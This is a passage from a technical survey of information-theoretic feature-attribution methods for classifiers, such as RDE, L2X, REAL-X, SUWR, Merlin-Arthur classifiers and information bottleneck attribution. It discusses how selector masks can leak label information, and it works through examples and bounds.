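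Kolek and colleagues allow RDE to use any measure of distortion, and the difference remains if we average the divergence instead of the squared error. If an input scores 0.9, and half of its fillings score 0.85 and half score 0.95, the average of the two divergences from 0.9 is 0.023 bits, while the divergence from the average score is still zero.

For Boolean functions, the two methods rank sets in the same order. If a set preserves the output with probability $p$, RDE's distortion is $(1-p)/2$ and L2X's is $-\log_2 p$, and both fall as $p$ rises. But L2X's distortion has no upper limit, so a set that almost never preserves the output can account for most of the average distortion over inputs.

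The variance term also stops mattering for fixed sets if we average RDE over all inputs and draw the fillings from the data. Given the shown features, the original input and its completion are then two independent draws from the same distribution. The average distortion is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\Phi(X)\mid X_S)\bigr],$$

and the bias and variance terms each contribute exactly half of it. Dropping the variance term would halve the distortion of every set and leave the ranking unchanged. So the penalty on variation can change the best explanation for a single input, but not the best fixed set for a whole dataset.

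### One input, its neighbourhood or the whole dataset

Mutual information is an average over inputs, so a set can be very informative in general but misleading for one particular input. The information that a set gives about one label, $\log_2\bigl(P(y\mid x_S)/P(y)\bigr)$, is called pointwise mutual information, and its average is the ordinary kind. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$, the values in bits are:

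| Fixed set | Average over all eight inputs | At the input (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| {3} | 0.55 | −1.32 |
| {1,2} | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 0.70 | −0.32 |

On average, $x_3$ is by far the most informative single feature, because $x_3=0$ determines the output. But at $(1,1,1)$, knowing $x_3$ makes the actual output less likely, as it did under RDE. The best fixed pair contains $x_3$, while the best pair for this input is {1,2}, so a method that picks one set for all inputs would explain this input badly. *MIST* (2025) presents a network trained to estimate mutual information from samples, and tests this kind of dataset-wide selection by learning one list of weights for 32 artificial features, two of which are informative.

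L2X avoids this problem by choosing a set for each input. Chen and colleagues prove that the best unrestricted selector picks, for every $x$, the set with the smallest expected value of $-\log P(Y\mid x_S)$. This expected value equals the divergence for that input plus a term that doesn't depend on the set. For $(1,1,1)$ and $k=2$, the selector picks {1,2}, as RDE does.

The explanation still depends on the dataset, because $P(Y\mid x_S)$ is an average over other inputs and the same selector network is used for all of them. If we train the selector on photographs from a different zoo, the map for the same photograph and classifier can change. RDE also needs a reference distribution, but it solves a separate problem for each input, so other inputs affect the map only through the choice of that distribution.

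Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, compute the mutual information in a neighbourhood of $x$. They draw random points from a ball around the input, label them with the classifier, and repeatedly add the feature that is most informative given those already chosen. They then train a small explanatory model on the selected features, of which there are typically at most five. In one test, they explained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the records of 779 people in a study of Parkinson's disease. For a two-class task, they combined many local models into a larger one, which matched the forest's predictions about 4% better than a combination of LIME models did.

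Relevance depends strongly on the radius of the ball. If the classifier gives the same label everywhere inside the ball, its output has no uncertainty, so every feature has zero mutual information with the output. The certified sets of Refaeli and colleagues become empty for the same reason.

### When the choice itself carries information

The link between information and distortion holds for a fixed set of shown features. If the set depends on the input, the observer can learn from which features appear as well as from their values.

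Let $k=1$ in the Boolean example. Judged by the fixed-set probabilities, the best choice is to show $x_1$ for the input $(1,1,1)$ and $x_3$ for the other seven. Four of the eight inputs have $x_3=0$, which settles the output. For each of the other four, the shown feature gives the correct output a probability of 0.75. The average log-loss is

$$\tfrac48\cdot 0+\tfrac48\cdot\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.75}=0.208\text{ bits},$$

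so the shown feature seems to carry $0.954-0.208=0.747$ bits.

An observer who knows the selection rule can do better. If $x_1$ appears, the input must be $(1,1,1)$, so the output is 1. If $x_3=1$ appears, the input is one of the three with output 0. The observer is never wrong, and one feature carries the full 0.954 bits. The predictor in L2X has the same advantage because it trains alongside the selector. With the hidden features set to zero, it receives only $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$, and can learn the right output for each.

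L2X's training objective therefore rewards the second quantity, whereas the proof about the best selector assumes that $P(Y\mid x_S)$ does not depend on the rule that chose $S$. For this reason, Covert and colleagues warn that L2X's predictor may not faithfully approximate the classifier's average output. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that a selector and predictor trained together can encode the class in the choice of features.

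### What the predictor is able to use

Even for a fixed set, the training objective reflects the ability of the predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence into a definition. Let $\mathcal V$ be the predictive family, the collection of all predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor $f$ gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every label, either from an input $x$ or from no input at all, written ∅. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

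$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\bigr]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

The first term is the lowest average log-loss without the input, and the second is the lowest with it. Xu and colleagues require that an observer can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

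Their main example is a set of encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power can learn as much about the sender's plans from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although no computation on the data can create mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about extracted features, which can be easier for a model to use than the raw input.

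In Kohavi and John's rule, the output is 1 exactly when two yes/no features differ, and the pair carries 1 bit about the output. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, can do no better than a constant guess of 50%, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature raises the usable information to 1 bit.

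For a fixed set $S$, adding $H(Y)$ to the highest value that L2X's objective can reach gives the usable information in $X_S$ for networks with the predictor's architecture, provided they can output any constant prediction. A low estimate can mean that the features are irrelevant or that the predictor is too weak to use them. The selector also favours features that the predictor can use easily. Suppose the data contain another feature that agrees with the classifier's output nine times out of ten, and let $k=2$. With logistic regression as the predictor, the pair that determines the output gives 0 bits, while the other feature with any partner gives 0.531. The selector would mark a feature that the classifier ignores and leave out one or both of the two that it uses. One can test for this by training a stronger predictor on the same sets and checking whether the estimate rises.

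A very flexible predictor has the opposite problem, because it can memorise the training data and make the features look more informative than they are. The variational bound is a lower bound only for averages over the true distribution, so we should compute the estimate on new inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ samples differs from the true usable information by at most

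$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the predictors' log-probabilities and $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. For $B=5$, $N=20{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.17 nats, about a quarter of the most that a two-class output can carry. The first term comes on top and can make the guarantee meaningless for a large network.

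The definition also applies to single inputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates a pointwise version by Ethayarajh and colleagues, which compares the log-probability of one label with and without the input. The paper uses a particular language model as an example of the observer. As with Shannon's version, a single value can be negative, which means that the model predicts the label better without the input.

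The observer can also be a person. In the film review experiment, the same kind of ten-word selection preserved about 91% of the labels for the classifier and 84.4% for human readers. A selector trained to inform a neural network can favour words that are informative to the network but not to a person, and the training objective can be high even when this happens.

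## Masks that give away the answer, and how to rule them out

Suppose half of the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a selector can reveal only one pixel of each to a predictor. It reveals the top-left pixel for every cat and the top-right pixel for every dog. If the two are trained together, the predictor can learn to identify the class perfectly from the pixel's position alone. L2X's training objective then reaches its maximum, which corresponds to one full bit of information about the class. But the corner pixels contain only wall or sky, which look the same in both kinds of photograph. The selector has classified the photograph itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, so the mask does not show which parts of the photograph distinguish cats from dogs.

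### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues prove that training a selector and a predictor together favours such codes. Their proofs cover methods that penalise each feature shown, such as INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019). INVASE gives each feature its own probability of being shown, so the number shown can vary between inputs, whereas L2X always draws the same number.

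If the input determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector shows at most one feature per input. For ten digits and 784 pixels, ten agreed pixel positions, one per digit, are more than enough. If the label is uncertain, the selector can encode the label probabilities in its choice of features. There are 307,721 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, so the selector can signal that many different predictions through pixel positions alone. L2X has no penalty, but it behaves the same way if the user chooses the smallest number of features that still allows accurate predictions.

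A jointly trained selector can also leave a feature out of the mask because that feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can select the right image and leave out troponin, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal. Jethani and colleagues prove that this omission improves the penalised objective whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose leaves use different sets of features.

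Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictor on random masks. They keep or hide each feature by a coin flip, regardless of the input, so which features are shown gives no information about the class. With enough data and capacity, the predictor learns the probability of each label given the values of any fixed set of features. They call this predictor EVAL-X when they use it to test finished masks. Their method REAL-X uses such a predictor to train a selector. They also built BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor jointly, to check that any improvement came from training them separately.

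On handwritten digits, a network that received all the pixels was right 97.8% of the time. The four selectors gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to chance for ten digits. EVAL-X may exaggerate the drop somewhat, because its random training masks keep about 392 pixels and almost never leave just one. On artificial data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate networks, one for each set of features, and found that it underestimated performance only slightly. But random masks cover every set when there are only 11 features, so this result may not hold for images. Still, the brightness of one pixel could hardly identify ten digits 96% of the time.

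They also trained the selectors to find enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The other methods often left out the margins of the heart, which a doctor must see to measure its width.

### Label leakage, feature leakage and encoding

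Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turn the problem into two definitions. Let $x_S$ be the shown values and $x_{\bar S}$ the hidden ones. A selector has no label leakage if learning that it chose $S$ leaves the odds on the label unchanged:

$$P(y\mid x_S)=P(y\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S).$$

It has no feature leakage if the same holds for the hidden values:

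$$P(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=P(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S).$$

Their example has two fair coin flips as features, and the label is their sum:

| Input | Shown | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | $x_1=1$ | 2 |
| (0,1) | $x_2=1$ | 1 |
| (1,0) | $x_2=0$ | 1 |
| (0,0) | nothing | 0 |

Every input produces a different display, so someone who knows the rule can recover both features and the label, even though the selector shows only 0.75 features on average. For someone who doesn't know the rule, seeing $x_1=1$ makes the label equally likely to be 1 or 2.

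Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values of those features. If two inputs agree on the shown features, the selector must be equally likely to show those features for both. The selector in the table violates this condition because it shows $x_1$ for $(1,1)$ but not for $(1,0)$.

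They meet the condition with a method called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the values uncovered so far to decide whether to stop or uncover more, and it can't hide a feature again. A hidden value therefore never influences the final mask. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$, SUWR could uncover $x_3$ first and stop if it is 0. Otherwise it could uncover $x_1$, stop if that is 0, and uncover $x_2$ only if necessary. The shown values always determine the output, and if the inputs are fair coin flips, the method shows 1.75 features on average.

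However, SUWR has to choose its first feature without using any part of the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values can occur and the selector must show exactly one feature, a leak-free choice can't depend on the input. This is a severe restriction for photographs, because the animal may be anywhere in the picture.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call an explanation "encoding" if the selector's choice of $S$ gives information about the label beyond the values in $S$. This is the same condition as label leakage. An explanation that reveals hidden values but nothing more about the label has feature leakage, but is not encoding by this definition.

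Encoding can look much more natural than a pixel in the corner. In one example from Puli and colleagues, a film review begins by mentioning a terrible day and then calls the film either good or not great. Suppose the selector shows "terrible" only when the verdict is bad. The word looks like a sensible reason for a negative label, although it describes the day and also occurs in positive reviews. They also report finding encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

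### A fair predictor doesn't remove all leakage

Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from reading a code. The selector, however, still looks at the whole input before choosing, and this can be enough for leakage. Puli and colleagues show it with three fair coin flips. The label agrees with $x_1$ 90% of the time if $x_3=1$, and with $x_2$ 90% of the time if $x_3=0$. Only one feature may be shown. The table gives the average log-loss in bits, where lower is better and a pure guess scores 1:

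| Rule | Scored on the shown value alone | Scored by someone who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| always show $x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| always show $x_1$ | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| show $x_1$ if $x_3=1$, otherwise $x_2$ | 0.637 | 0.469 |

The last rule encodes $x_3$, yet it gets the best score even from an ideal EVAL-X, which uses only the shown value. This predictor gives $x_1$ only a 70% chance of being right, because it doesn't have access to $x_3$. The selector shows a feature that is right 90% of the time, and that alone improves the score.

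Puli and colleagues therefore distinguish weak and strong detectors of encoding. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations without encoding. A strong detector also scores every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, and that even the weak guarantee holds only if there is no cap on the number of features the selector can show. ROAR, which removes the marked features and trains a new model on the rest, is not even a weak detector. In the example, the features that remain after removing those marked by the encoding rule contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives that rule a perfect score.

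Their own measure of encoding is the mutual information between the label and the event "the selector chose $S$", given the values in $S$. It is zero exactly when there is no encoding. In the example it is 0.147 bits. They use it to build STRIPE-X, which they prove is a strong detector. It is hard to estimate for images, because it requires the probability of each label given arbitrary sets of pixels, with and without knowledge of the selector's choice.

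The same effect explains a puzzling result from Oosterhuis and colleagues. They used all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no features to compute the best accuracy a leak-free selector can reach for each average number of shown features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet (a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection) and REAL-X all beat this limit, which is possible only with leakage. REAL-X leaks even though its predictor can't decode the mask, because its selector sees the hidden values when it chooses which features to show.

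SUWR stayed close to the limit without exceeding it, and it also did well on new data. On three artificial datasets in which one feature determines which others matter, it always showed that feature. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions separate two classes, was between 0.810 and 0.896, close to the 0.818 to 0.902 of a predictor given exactly the right features. REAL-X scored between 0.748 and 0.842. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit.

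### Switch features and random replacement

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies leakage under weaker assumptions than those of Jethani and colleagues. A switch feature affects the output only through the range its value falls in. In the paper's example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate below 20 °C and of iced drinks above it, so temperature matters every day, but only through whether it is above or below 20 °C.

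A selector can hide the temperature on warm days, and the predictor can treat a hidden temperature as warm. The predictions are as good as before, and the selector avoids the penalty for one feature. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector that leaves out the switch feature for some inputs therefore scores better on the training objective than one that always shows it. The argument holds for any number of classes and for numerical outputs. The joint system can leave out the feature at least as often as its value falls in the most likely range, which is half the time if the switch is the sign of a normally distributed variable.

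They tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, including one such switch:

| Method | Inputs with the switch identified | Relevant features found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |

INVASE's result fits the theory closely. Adding the switch by hand wherever INVASE had missed it would raise its share of relevant features found to more than 99%. L2X is weaker evidence because it always selected five features here, so leaving out the switch did not reduce its penalty. With 10,000 training examples, it also found only 30% of the relevant features even on a dataset without a switch, so poor training may explain much of its failure.

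Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but, like RDE, blends each feature with a random replacement, which it draws from that feature's own distribution. The predictor can therefore no longer recognise a hidden temperature by its artificial value of 0. During training, the penalty on the mask rises with the square of the elapsed time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to show less.

Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage would be impossible with a 0/1 mask and replacements drawn from the data given the shown features. The completed input would then have the same distribution as a real one. But their argument treats the set of shown features as fixed, while the selector chooses it by looking at the input. Suppose 100 background pixels are black or white at random, whatever the animal. The selector keeps only the black ones for cats and only the white ones for dogs, and hides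 everything else. Half of the replacements come out black, so the completed background is about 75% black for cats and 25% black for dogs. The predictor can read the class from a background that contains no information about it. (They acknowledge this dependence when they discuss knockoffs, another way of generating replacements, but not in their main argument.)

So the evidence for Hide&Seek is experimental. It is fairly strong for small tables, where the method identified the switch for more than 99% of inputs even when all the features had a correlation of 0.9. With 89 irrelevant features added, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely selected features, fell to between 66 and 77 out of 100 on the three switch datasets, and INVASE did better on one of the three.

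### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Training with an adversary is another way to stop a mask from encoding the answer. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) train three programs, named after characters in a protocol from complexity theory. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a few features of an input. Merlin selects features that should lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana selects features from the same input that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which of the two selected the features, and Arthur may answer "Don't know".

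In the cat and dog example, Merlin's code fails when Morgana shows the top-right pixel of a cat image, because Arthur then answers "dog". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both corner pixels. Merlin can then get a correct answer only by showing something that cats have and dogs lack.

Completeness and soundness measure how well this works, and both can be estimated on test data. Completeness is the probability that Arthur is right when Merlin selects the features. Soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues compute each measure separately for the two classes and use the lower value.

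The average precision, $\Pr(M)$, measures how informative Merlin's features are in themselves. It is the probability that two inputs belong to the same class, where the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn from all inputs that contain the feature values Merlin selected from the first. The second draw ignores which features Merlin would have selected for the new input, so encoding the class in the choice of features can't raise the precision. The corner pixels have a precision of 0.5.

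Precision leads to mutual information in two steps. If a feature has precision $p$, the remaining uncertainty about a two-class label is $H_b(p)$, the entropy of the probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. This function curves downwards, so the average of the entropies is at most the entropy of the average precision. The average information in Merlin's features is therefore at least

$$H(Y)-H_b\bigl(\Pr(M)\bigr).$$

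If the classes are balanced, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. With an average precision of 0.95, the features then carry at least $1-H_b(0.95)=1-0.286=0.714$ bits on average. If half of the features have precision 1 and half have precision 0.9, the average precision is still 0.95, but they carry 0.766 bits. An average of 0.95 also means that at most a quarter of the inputs get features with a precision below 0.8.

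Because photographs rarely share pixel values, Wäldchen and colleagues bound the precision from the two error rates instead of measuring it. If completeness is at least $1-\epsilon_c$ and Morgana succeeds with probability at most $\epsilon_s$, then for balanced classes

$$\Pr(M)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+r\,\epsilon_s},\qquad r=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses, so a weak adversary increases $r$, while κ describes the data. With $r=1$, a completeness of 98% and a 3% success rate for Morgana, the precision is at least 0.95, as in the case above. With $r=10$ and the same error rates, the guaranteed precision drops to 0.75, which corresponds to 0.18 bits of information.

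Wäldchen and colleagues call κ the asymmetric feature correlation, and illustrate it with a fruit and fish example in which κ is 6. Six images in class A each show a different fruit, and a seventh shows six different fish. Class B has six images with one of these fish each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for class A and a fish for class B, and Arthur then misclassifies only one image in seven. But each fruit and each fish appears exactly once in each class, so no single feature indicates the class. Morgana can't exploit this, because the misleading features in each class are all in one image.

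Nobody knows how to compute κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and $1/\alpha$ are moderate, and suspect that even when κ is large, Merlin would find it hard to discover the features that exploit it. Their theory also assumes two classes and a single correct class for every input. Unlike earlier guarantees, theirs don't require independent features or a model of the data.

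In one experiment, the classifier, Arthur, was trained on census records to accept only men. Merlin showed Arthur one feature per person and was penalised for showing the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur told them apart as well as before. With the requirement, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. With a higher penalty, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%.

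Marital status and relationship were at first removed from the records because they are strongly correlated with sex. When these features were left in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. Such features really are informative about sex, so no bound on mutual information would exclude them.

They also tested the bound on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, where some small sets of pixels recur in enough images to estimate the precision. The guaranteed precision was always below the estimate, slightly for larger masks and far below for very small ones, so the guarantee is weakest for the shortest explanations. The experiments are small, and the method builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. Applying it to an existing classifier would require using that classifier's decisions as the labels.

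### Masks for a fixed classifier

RDE optimises a mask against a fixed classifier, so the classifier cannot learn to infer the answer from which features the mask keeps. If the mask keeps only the top-left pixel of a cat photo and random values replace the rest, an ordinary classifier is unlikely to output "cat". The distortion stays high, so RDE does not select this mask. This rules out the extreme failures that Jethani and colleagues found, but the choice of features can still carry information about the answer.

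Take Puli and colleagues' rule without the noise as the fixed classifier. It outputs $x_1$ if $x_3=1$ and $x_2$ if $x_3=0$. With coin flips as replacements, showing a single feature preserves the output with these probabilities:

| Input | Output | Show $x_1$ | Show $x_2$ | Show $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With a budget of one feature, RDE selects $x_1$ for the first input and $x_2$ for the second. The two inputs differ only in $x_3$, the switch feature, yet both maps again assign it zero, even though no predictor was trained. With a budget of two features, RDE also selects $x_3$, and the two selected features determine the output.

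Requiring fidelity limits this kind of leakage. Suppose the shown values preserve a yes/no output with probability at least δ when the hidden values are replaced by draws from the data distribution conditioned on the shown values. Someone who predicts the output from the shown values, ignoring how the mask was chosen, then has a log-loss of at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, so knowing the selection rule can reduce this loss by at most that much. The bound is 0.074 bits for δ = 0.95 and zero for a sufficient set. A mask that shows a sufficient set may still reveal hidden values, but it reveals nothing more about the output. Limiting only the mask's size gives no such bound, so a report should state the δ that a small mask achieves.

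A mask can also form a shape that the classifier already recognises, like the ear-shaped piece of plain wall in the discussion of ShearletX.

The code can return in full if part of the system is retrained on optimised masks, for example if the classifier is fine-tuned to handle missing pixels better. The classifier can then learn which masks go with which class, as the predictor in L2X does. An infilling network trained on optimised masks could likewise learn to fill in a cat whenever it receives a mask typical of cats. Training either network on random masks, as Jethani and colleagues do with their predictor, avoids this.

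## Relevance in bits: limiting information flow with noise

The methods described so far measure an explanation's size by counting the features it keeps, fully or in part. Another family limits how much information reaches the decision, measures it in bits, and marks where it comes from. These methods build on the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method*.

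Rate-distortion theory needs a distortion measure, and whoever chooses this measure also decides which features count as relevant. For speech, nobody knows exactly which parts of the sound matter to a listener. But we often have a second variable that settles the question, such as a transcript of the spoken words. The bottleneck compresses a signal $X$ into a representation $Z$ that stays informative about this second variable $Y$:

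$$\min_{p(z\mid x)}\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

If β is 0, the best representation maps every signal to the same point. As β grows, $Z$ keeps more and more detail.

The objective generalises an older idea from statistics. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias ten times. The number of heads contains all the information about the bias that the full record of tosses does, so statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. It is also minimal, because we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. If every bias is equally likely, the full record has an entropy of 8.4 bits and the number of heads has 3.5. The difference of almost 5 bits describes the order of the tosses, which is irrelevant to the bias.

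A minimal sufficient statistic has the smallest $I(X;Z)$ among all representations with $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that sufficient statistics usually grow with the amount of data, except for distributions in the exponential families. As *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the bottleneck therefore relaxes the requirement by allowing the map from $X$ to $Z$ to be random and $Z$ to lose some of the information about $Y$. For example, recording only whether the coin showed more than five heads takes at most one bit and still tells us something about the bias.

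The true class probabilities are a minimal sufficient statistic of a photograph for its label. They compress the photograph greatly but don't indicate where in the image the evidence is. To get a relevance map, we have to restrict $Z$ to representations tied to locations in the input.

### Blending activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, do this by adding noise inside a trained network. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), works as follows:

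1. Feed the image into the network and take the output $R$ of one intermediate layer. This is a grid of positions with many numbers (channels) at each. I'll call each number a unit.
2. Estimate the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of every unit from a collection of images.
3. Blend each activation with random noise $\varepsilon_i$ that has the same mean and variance: $Z_i=s_iR_i+(1-s_i)\varepsilon_i$.
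4. Pass $Z$ through the rest of the network and compute the classification loss $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.
5. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each $Z_i$ from pure noise, and add these up to get $L_I$.
6. Adjust the mask $s$ to lower $L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\beta L_I$, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

Here β multiplies the information term, so a larger β lets less information through, the reverse of its effect in Tishby's formula.

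The mask starts at about 0.993 everywhere, which leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged. The optimisation then takes ten gradient steps, each with ten draws of the noise, so one map takes 100 evaluations. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask slightly during optimisation, because some layers skip positions, which would otherwise make the mask form a grid pattern. To draw the map, they add up the divergences over the channels at each position and enlarge the result to the image size.

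Given the activation, $Z_i$ is Gaussian with mean $s_iR_i+(1-s_i)\mu_i$ and standard deviation $(1-s_i)\sigma_i$. Writing $z_i=(R_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the divergence from pure noise is

$$-\ln(1-s_i)+\tfrac12\bigl[(1-s_i)^2+s_i^2z_i^2\bigr]-\tfrac12\ \text{ nats}.$$

For an even blend ($s_i=0.5$) and an activation two standard deviations from the mean, this gives $0.693+0.625-0.5=0.818$ nats, or 1.18 bits. Other blends give these values in bits:

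| Mask entry $s_i$ | Activation at the mean | Activation two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |

An activation exactly at its mean still gets 0.46 bits at an even blend, because the narrower spread of $Z_i$ shows that the activation was not far from the mean. As the mask entry approaches 1, the divergence grows without limit. A continuous number transmitted without noise carries infinitely many bits, so the method never keeps a unit completely.

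### Why the count is an upper bound

The mutual information $I(R;Z)$ is an average divergence too, but it compares the distribution of $Z$ for a given activation with $P(Z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all images. Nobody can compute $P(Z)$ for a real network. Schulz and colleagues therefore replace it with the pure-noise distribution $Q$, following the approach of *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). This can only raise the average:

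$$\mathbb E_R\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q)\bigr]=I(R;Z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ I(R;Z).$$

For one unit with Gaussian activations and a mask entry fixed at 0.5, the blend transmits 0.5 bits, but the formula gives 0.64. The formula's value is too high because averaging two independent quantities halves their variance, so $Z$ is less spread out than the pure noise in $Q$.

Correlations make the overestimate larger, because $Q$ treats all units as independent. If two such units always have the same activation, the formula gives 1.28 bits for the pair, although together they transmit only 0.79 bits. Neighbouring positions in an image network often respond to the same edge or texture, so the total for a real layer can be much too high.

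The bound also applies only to the average over images, whereas a heatmap describes a single image. For the Gaussian unit above, an activation two standard deviations from the mean gets 1.18 bits when we compare it with $Q$, but 1.58 bits with the true $P(Z)$. (This is a calculation from the definitions, not a result from the paper.) The map's value can therefore be too low for one image, even though the average over images never is.

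### What a zero guarantees

A unit gets exactly zero bits only if its mask entry is 0, and then the later layers receive only noise from it. If the network still outputs the correct class, the unit's activation was not necessary for that output. This holds whether or not the units are independent.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use the unit's information when there is no noise. For example, a photograph with two dogs contains more evidence than the network needs, so the map may leave out one of them. Likewise, the network may use features that an RDE mask sets to zero.

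Schulz and colleagues also extend the guarantee to regions that score *close to* zero, which is harder to justify. The layer they use in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 400,000 units. If each transmitted 0.01 bits, the total could reach 4,000 bits, far more than it takes to identify one of the 1,000 classes.

The choice of layer also affects how precisely the map locates relevant pixels. A unit in the middle of the network depends on a patch of pixels much wider than its own place on the map. A pixel where the map is zero can therefore still affect the decision through neighbouring units, so the guarantee covers the activation but not the pixel. Later layers have larger patches and a coarser grid, which makes the enlarged map blurrier.

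### How the bits compare with RDE

RDE uses the same kind of blend, but the noise replaces input features, so later layers can recover a hidden pixel only by inferring it from other pixels. IBA leaves the input image unchanged, but its noise is independent from unit to unit, so later layers still receive unusual combinations of activations. IBA also requires access to the network's internal layers, whereas RDE can treat the classifier as a single function.

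The two methods also measure the rate differently. For a mask entry of 0.5, RDE adds 0.5 to the rate whatever the feature's value is, while IBA adds 0.46 bits for an activation at its mean and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations away. A mask entry of 1, which keeps the feature completely, adds 1 to the rate in RDE and infinitely many bits in IBA.

The distortion of an RDE mask concerns the classifier score, and anyone can check it by sampling. The bits in IBA measure how much of the layer's activity gets through, most of which may have nothing to do with the class. At the recommended β, the average divergence in ResNet-50 is 0.098 per unit, which adds up to tens of thousands of bits for the whole layer, while the label of an ImageNet photograph has at most 10 bits. A region with 3 bits per pixel therefore doesn't contribute 3 bits of evidence for the class.

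Schulz and colleagues argue that bits give an absolute scale for comparing regions, inputs and models. I think this works for regions of one image, and roughly for images that share a network, a layer and a value of β. I doubt it works between models, because their layers differ in the number of units and in how correlated those units are.

### One mask per image or a trained network

The steps above describe the per-sample version, which optimises a new mask for every image. In the readout version, a small second network predicts the mask from activations at several depths. Like the selector in L2X, this network trains once on the whole training set, but the classifier stays fixed, so the classifier can't learn to decode the mask.

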